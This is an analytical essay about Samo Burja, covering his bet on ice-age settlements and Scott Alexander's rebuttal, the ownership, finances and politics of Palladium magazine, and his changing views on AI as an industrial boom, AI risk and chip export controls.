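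He then offered to bet that within twenty years, by 2041, we will know of at least one permanent settlement more than 20,000 years old. He proposed a Long Bet, a public wager on a registry that the Long Now Foundation runs. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, says the registry never really caught on, although Warren Buffett used it for his famous bet against hedge funds. There is no record of anyone accepting Burja's offer.

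The terms of the bet would need to be more precise. At Ohalo II, by the Sea of Galilee, people were gathering and apparently sowing cereals 23,000 years ago, and some archaeologists think they lived there all year round. If a camp of half a dozen huts counts as a permanent settlement, Burja had arguably already won when he offered the bet. He seems to have meant something bigger, because he had just written about settlements of "hundreds or thousands of people". When Palladium (2021) announced a podcast on the essay, it said he would bet on finding cities that predate the last ice age. That would be a far bolder bet, since the last glacial period began more than 100,000 years ago.

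### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, published "Against Ice Age Civilizations" in early 2023. He complained that people rarely say how advanced they think these civilisations were, and proposed three levels: the builders of Stonehenge, Egypt under the pharaohs, and Britain in the 1700s. He found strong evidence against the two higher levels and weak evidence against the lowest. The notes to the audio version (SSC Podcast, 2023) refer readers to Burja and the economist Robin Hanson for more of the debate.

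His first argument is about sea level, which has risen by about 120 metres since the ice age. He pointed out that if it rose that much again, the top 80 metres of the Great Pyramid would still be above water. Rising seas therefore can't have hidden every trace of an earlier Egypt, unless its people built only near the coast. This matters more for believers in Atlantis than for Burja, whose main examples are inland.

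The second argument does affect Burja. Geneticists can estimate where and when people domesticated each major crop. People domesticated wheat near Karaca Dağ in Turkey around 9000 BC, and they domesticated barley, rice and cattle after the ice age too. Alexander asked what an earlier civilisation would have eaten. It might have had its own crops and lost them, but he noted that societies almost never lose agriculture when they collapse. Manioc and squash survived in the Amazon even though European diseases killed most people there. Göbekli Tepe is only about sixty miles from Karaca Dağ, so its builders may well have domesticated wheat.

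Alexander's third argument, about pollution, is that lead in human bones starts to rise around 5000 BC, when people learned to use lead to purify gold and silver. He thought this ruled out an ice age society like Britain's, but conceded that it was no evidence against one like the society at Göbekli Tepe.

Some of his readers on Astral Codex Ten argued that older societies were possible. One, who had written about the Calusa of Florida for the magazine *Aeon*, said that they took tribute from an area the size of Belgium and dug a canal four kilometres long. Archaeologists largely overlooked them until the 1970s, even though Spanish colonists had described them, so the reader thought we have probably missed similar peoples from the ice age. The same reader pointed out that the cereals at Ohalo II included more domestic-type plants than wild stands do. Another replied that early domestication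 makes it harder to explain why people who could grow crops left no towns on land that is still dry. A third argued that farming would hardly have been worthwhile at the coldest point of the ice age, when the air held too little carbon dioxide for good harvests.

Alexander ended by giving a 20% chance that anyone will ever find architecture from before 11,000 BC that equals or surpasses Göbekli Tepe. His forecast and Burja's bet have different criteria, so both men could turn out to be right. Burja would win the bet if someone found a village of wooden huts from 19,000 BC, even though it would not equal Göbekli Tepe. A stone temple from 12,000 BC would count against Alexander's forecast but would not win Burja the bet.

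Burja's only known direct reply is a tweet of 3 March 2023, which the link-sharing site upcarta preserves. He called the essay interesting, nuanced and well argued, but said he ultimately disagreed, without saying where he thought it went wrong.

He hasn't given up the thesis. Palladium later titled a print issue "Long History", and on 21 August 2026 he lectured on the subject in San Francisco. According to Palladium's announcement, our ancestors lived in permanent towns and villages for tens of thousands of years, perhaps hundreds of thousands, on fish and food from forests that they sometimes gardened. This answers Alexander's question about food better than early farming did, because people who fish and tend wild trees needn't leave domesticated crops behind. It also brings Burja closer to what archaeologists accept, since the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean were living in villages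 about 15,000 years ago, before anyone there farmed. But those villages are only a few thousand years older than Göbekli Tepe, and nobody has yet found a town from the tens of thousands of years before them.

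## Palladium Magazine, @SamoBurja and his commentary on AI

Burja was a contributor to Palladium when it published his ice age essay in 2021, and he was leading its editorial board by 2026, when it announced his lecture on the same subject.

Wolf Tivy and Jonah Bennett, both then at Leverage, founded Palladium in September 2018. Flux's contributor biography, *Jonah Bennett*, gives their motive as a shortage of responsible, high-quality journalism. Bennett had spent four years reporting on national security and served as editor-in-chief. The magazine has sent writers to places such as Xinjiang, Venezuela and Hungary.

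A nonprofit, the American Governance Foundation, owns Palladium. The foundation's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2024) shows that it raised $154,036 in 2018 and spent only $12,409, almost all of it on launching the magazine. Tivy was president and Bennett secretary-treasurer, and neither took a salary.

Burja first appeared as a podcast guest in 2019. In August 2020 he wrote the essay "Reform Is Driven by Rising Elites" for Palladium, and that October he returned to the podcast to explain why he thought regulation of online speech was unavoidable. According to Manifold, he became chair of the editorial board in 2024. Tivy, who had also been editor-in-chief, still signed the foundation's tax return as president that November. By 24 November 2026, Palladium listed Burja as editor-in-chief and Tivy as editor-at-large. The exact date of the change is unconfirmed.

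Burja became chair at a bad time for the magazine's finances. The foundation's revenue fell from $1.63 million in 2022 to $599,000 in 2023, when it spent $1.13 million and used up half its reserves. Impala, a site that summarises charity filings, puts its 2024 revenue at $334,300 and its budget at $575,300. If the foundation spent that whole budget, it ended the year with about $260,000, or less than six months' costs. Palladium later titled an appeal to readers *we almost died last year*, which was probably not much of an exaggeration.

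The magazine is free to read online and carries no advertising, so it depends on members and donors. In late 2025 the cheapest Palladium membership cost $60 a month, or $180 per quarterly print issue. Donors in 2023 included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. In 2026 a sponsor called Pardon is underwriting the print and online editions with what Palladium calls a major gift. The amount is undisclosed.

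Bismarck Analysis helps manage Palladium's daily operations, editorial work and social media. Burja thus edits a magazine owned by a charity, while his company does much of the work of running it. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the foundation pays Bismarck or Bismarck subsidises the magazine. In Burja's terms, his power as editor is borrowed, because the foundation can dismiss him, but doing so would be hard if it relies on his company's staff.

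### Palladium's politics

Palladium calls itself non-partisan. American law bars charities of its kind from supporting candidates, and the foundation reported no campaigning or lobbying in 2023. These limits don't prevent it from having a political programme. Its early editors called for a "post-liberal synthesis", and Tivy discussed on the podcast Other Life how a network of outsider institutions could reboot the American government.

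Critics place the founders much further to the right. Laurenson counts both among the neoreactionaries at Leverage. In 2019 the journalist Hannah Gais reported in Splinter, a news site, that Bennett had been a big part of a private white nationalist email group between 2015 and 2018. According to The National Memo's *Leaked E-Mails Show Links Between Racist Networks And ‘Mainstream’ Conservatives*, Gais also accused Bennett of slipping extremist views into articles for an earlier employer, the Daily Caller. Bennett denied the connection. The allegations are serious, but they concern Bennett, mostly in the years before Palladium existed, and are not evidence about Burja's views or what the magazine prints now.

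Palladium's recent articles are better evidence of that. Between 20 July and 13 November 2026, the magazine published 18 pieces, none by Burja. Contributors praised the English country house for shaping a worthy elite, warned that wealth taxes could destroy privately owned companies, and urged ambitious projects to learn from a Hindu nationalist organisation that had remade Indian society. Others wrote about Brazil's reformist Mission Party and Chinese fish farming. Few of these subjects are associated with either American party, though several writers plainly admire strong elites and disciplined movements.

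Seven of the 18 were mainly about AI. Daniel Francis argued that Chinese open-source models could cripple American laboratories economically unless Washington responded well. Stephanie Wakefield thought AI had replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. Gavin Morrison wanted new ways to measure systems made up of many AI agents. In a related essay, Charles Rosenbauer argued that computing is short of ideas rather than computing power, which is close to Burja's 2024 view but quite far from his current one. Wolf Tivy argued in a 2023 Palladium essay that nobody can align AI because agency is inherently unstable.

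### X, podcasts and talks

Burja posts on X as @SamoBurja. The account's banner was once a drawing of the Great Filter, the hypothesis that something prevents life from spreading through the universe. He has said that many anonymous accounts with an obsessive interest in a niche industry understand it better than financial professionals do.

His regular outlet is Live Players, a weekly podcast with Erik Torenberg, an investor who founded the Turpentine podcast network. In December 2023, *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Peter Thiel each tick differently* (Mollman, 2023) reported in Fortune on an episode in which Burja compared how three live players respond to conventional wisdom. He said that Altman, the head of OpenAI, says "Yes, and", while Thiel says "No, but". He said of Musk, "I don't think Elon's even listening."

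Much of the other attention comes from people Burja already works with. Torenberg also co-hosted The Cognitive Revolution, where Burja gave an interview about AI in 2024, and has since joined the venture capital firm a16z, where Burja gave an interview on the firm's show in June 2026. These hosts know his work well but are less likely than a stranger to press him on it.

Burja says he once spoke at an effective altruism conference. His talk at Davos is hard to identify because none of his biographies gives the year or session, and many organisations hold events there alongside the official World Economic Forum programme. Palladium partners with the Forum's Strategic Intelligence platform and has reported from Davos, but neither fact shows when or at which event he spoke.

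### AI as an industrial boom

Burja gave his fullest account of AI in 2026, in The Singularity's *The AI Boom Is Actually an Industrial Revolution*, the first episode of a podcast about investing in AI, recorded the day before SpaceX's stock market debut. The host, introduced as Nevin, is almost certainly Nevin Freeman, his old colleague from Leverage, who later co-founded the cryptocurrency company Reserve. Both men had a financial interest in the subject. The host mentioned that Reserve would soon release products tracking the AI supply chain. Burja, asked about his investments, said that ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was still a good idea and that his holdings mostly follow Bismarck's research.

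In the interview, Burja also said he moved from Europe to the United States in 2014, a year before he joined Leverage. He said his firm had been working in its present way for seven or eight years, which suggests he founded it in about 2018.

His argument starts with what AI companies have to buy. Their data centres need chips, which come largely from TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and ASML needs extremely smooth mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany. The data centres also need more electricity than the grid can supply, so their owners order gas turbines from South Korea and the United States. The chain extends to cement, ordinary steel and people to install the equipment.

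Burja thinks AI probably needs at least another hundredfold increase in computing power. If so, he expects the resulting equipment orders to be large enough to restart industrial growth. Factories could spread their fixed costs over many more turbines and mirrors, making each one cheaper, and other industries would then find uses for them. A summary of his a16z interview, *Samo Burja on Growth, Energy, and AI* (Jaffee and Burja, 2026), calls this a "demand shock".

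But the cheaper goods might take years to arrive. Until suppliers have built more factories, a surge in orders raises prices, and data centres can outbid everyone else. Burja expects data centres to push up the price of natural gas in Europe and China. That would help gas companies, which he recommends as investments, but hurt the manufacturers who are supposed to benefit from the boom.

His boldest prediction is that the Netherlands might suddenly have 10% economic growth, as he says Taiwan did in a recent quarter. The Taiwanese figure is plausible, since its economy grew by more than 8% in 2025. The Dutch economy grew by about 2%. Dutch output is about €1.2 trillion a year, so 10% growth would add roughly €120 billion, whereas ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion. Burja believes that the companies around ASML are together at least as large, and probably two or three times larger.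 Even if they are three times larger, the whole group would have to almost double its sales in a year. It would actually need to grow more than that, because some of the revenue pays for imports such as the German mirrors. TSMC's sales equal more than a tenth of Taiwan's output, while ASML's equal less than 3% of Dutch output. The Netherlands will probably benefit from the boom, but 10% growth is very unlikely.

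Burja doubts that anyone in South Korea, Taiwan or the Pearl River Delta is losing a job to AI, and he expects most Dutch workers to keep theirs. These four places are favourable examples because they all make the equipment that AI companies are buying. They provide little evidence about office workers in countries that only buy the software. Burja does think AI will reorganise much of the software industry and make custom programs cheaper.

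### What has changed since 2024

Burja sounded quite different on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Live Players*, recorded during the 2024 American election campaign. He told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he would bet on the company with the best AI scientists, not the one with the most computing power. He thought results had already departed from the scaling laws, which predict how models improve as companies train them with more data and computing power. He also thought investors were overvaluing computing power and undervaluing basic science.

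He also said that AI agents broke down into incoherence and that chatbots were too "low grade" for his own research. He saw no chance that AI as it then worked would lift economic growth to 5 or 6%. He had underestimated how quickly the existing methods would improve, and by 2026 he was saying that large companies had access to "coding super intelligence".

The two positions overlap. In 2024 he already wanted the United States to produce far more electricity and chips in case AI became a hardware race, and in 2026 he still accepted that a new design could make today's enormous data centres unnecessary. He now predicts growth from building machines for AI, while his earlier doubts were about growth from using it. But his emphasis has clearly shifted from scientists to factories, and he did not explain why in the 2026 interview.

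In 2024, Burja said that superintelligence was not five years away and that he would bet on this with anyone. The forecast is still open, since the five years would end in late 2029.

### Live players in the AI industry

In 2026 Burja again named Musk and Altman as live players, and added "someone at Anthropic". To identify live players, he looks for repeated, successful changes of strategy, preferably in unrelated fields, because most new ideas fail. He thinks Samsung is probably not a live player, though most of its divisions function well. He also thinks Apple is failing to adapt to AI.

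"Someone at Anthropic" shows a weakness in this method. Burja infers from a company's frequent successful adjustments that there must be a live player inside it, but a company with good procedures and many capable managers might adjust just as well without one. He would need to say in advance who counts as a live player, just as he would with great founders.

He named no government as a live player in that interview. When Labenz asked in 2024 which players outside America and China were worth watching, Burja said he expected a formidable Indian technology company within five or ten years. He also saw a chance for France if it kept recruiting AI talent to Paris, but said he had become more pessimistic after President Macron "stepped down". Macron had lost a parliamentary election that summer but was still president.

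### Risk and regulation

Burja gives our civilisation a 30% chance of reaching the singularity, by which he means AI advancing so far that it transforms everything. The other 70% includes political and economic decay, lost knowledge and stagnation, as well as wars or accidents in which people misuse early AI so badly that society has to start again. He imagines people thousands of years from now marvelling that twenty-first-century primitives built data centres. He didn't divide up the 70%, so it is impossible to say how much of his pessimism concerns AI itself.

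He thinks the size of the industry provides some safety. If progress depends on vast amounts of hardware, no company can achieve it alone. ASML has power over TSMC, TSMC over Nvidia, and Nvidia over Anthropic, while the American government has power over ASML. He also thinks competition between laboratories makes it harder for any of them to hide a breakthrough or act alone. He argues that a single company led by a live player might move just as fast with far fewer constraints.

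This is a good argument against one company secretly taking control, but a weaker one against accidents. Suppliers will stop a customer only if they want to, and they earn more when the customer builds more. Burja compared Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a central banker, and joked that his mandate was to increase demand for Nvidia's chips as much as humanly possible. If Burja is right, Huang is unlikely to refuse an order because a model seems dangerous.

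Burja admires Anthropic but distrusts its reasoning that bad people will build AI if good people don't, because everyone believes they are the good people. He says that shared moral beliefs are poor evidence of good character and that a group that relies on them will fail to trust the right outsiders. He had a similar worry in 2024, when he proposed an AI research agency modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, and wanted effective altruists to make up no more than half of it.

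In 2024, Burja was most emphatic about military AI, warning that armed forces would train systems to win conflicts and neglect safety, which could end in human extinction. Labenz asked him about a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for America to hold China back, use its lead to make AI safe, and then offer to share the benefits. Burja replied that China would not believe the offer. He also doubted that any committee in Washington could solve the safety problem, and thought that keeping the technology secret would mean policing Americans' use of the internet. He preferred to treat China as an economic rival for the next fifty years.

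Burja's position on regulating AI models is less clear. He wanted a special zone for chip factories, free of most rules, with the government buying the output. But in 2026, when his host brought up Anthropic's call for compulsory safety tests, he talked about the companies' strategies and didn't say whether he supported the tests.

He has said more about export controls, though his comments in the two interviews are somewhat at odds. In 2024 he called the American ban on selling advanced chips to China "too little, too late", since it gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and said that such a policy might have worked in 2010. In 2026 he praised the first Trump administration for blocking ASML's sales of its most advanced machines to China in 2018, and said that America would otherwise have no lead in AI. He could hold both views, because a chip-making machine is much harder to replace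 than a chip, but if a measure from 2018 preserved the American lead, then 2010 was not the last chance to act.
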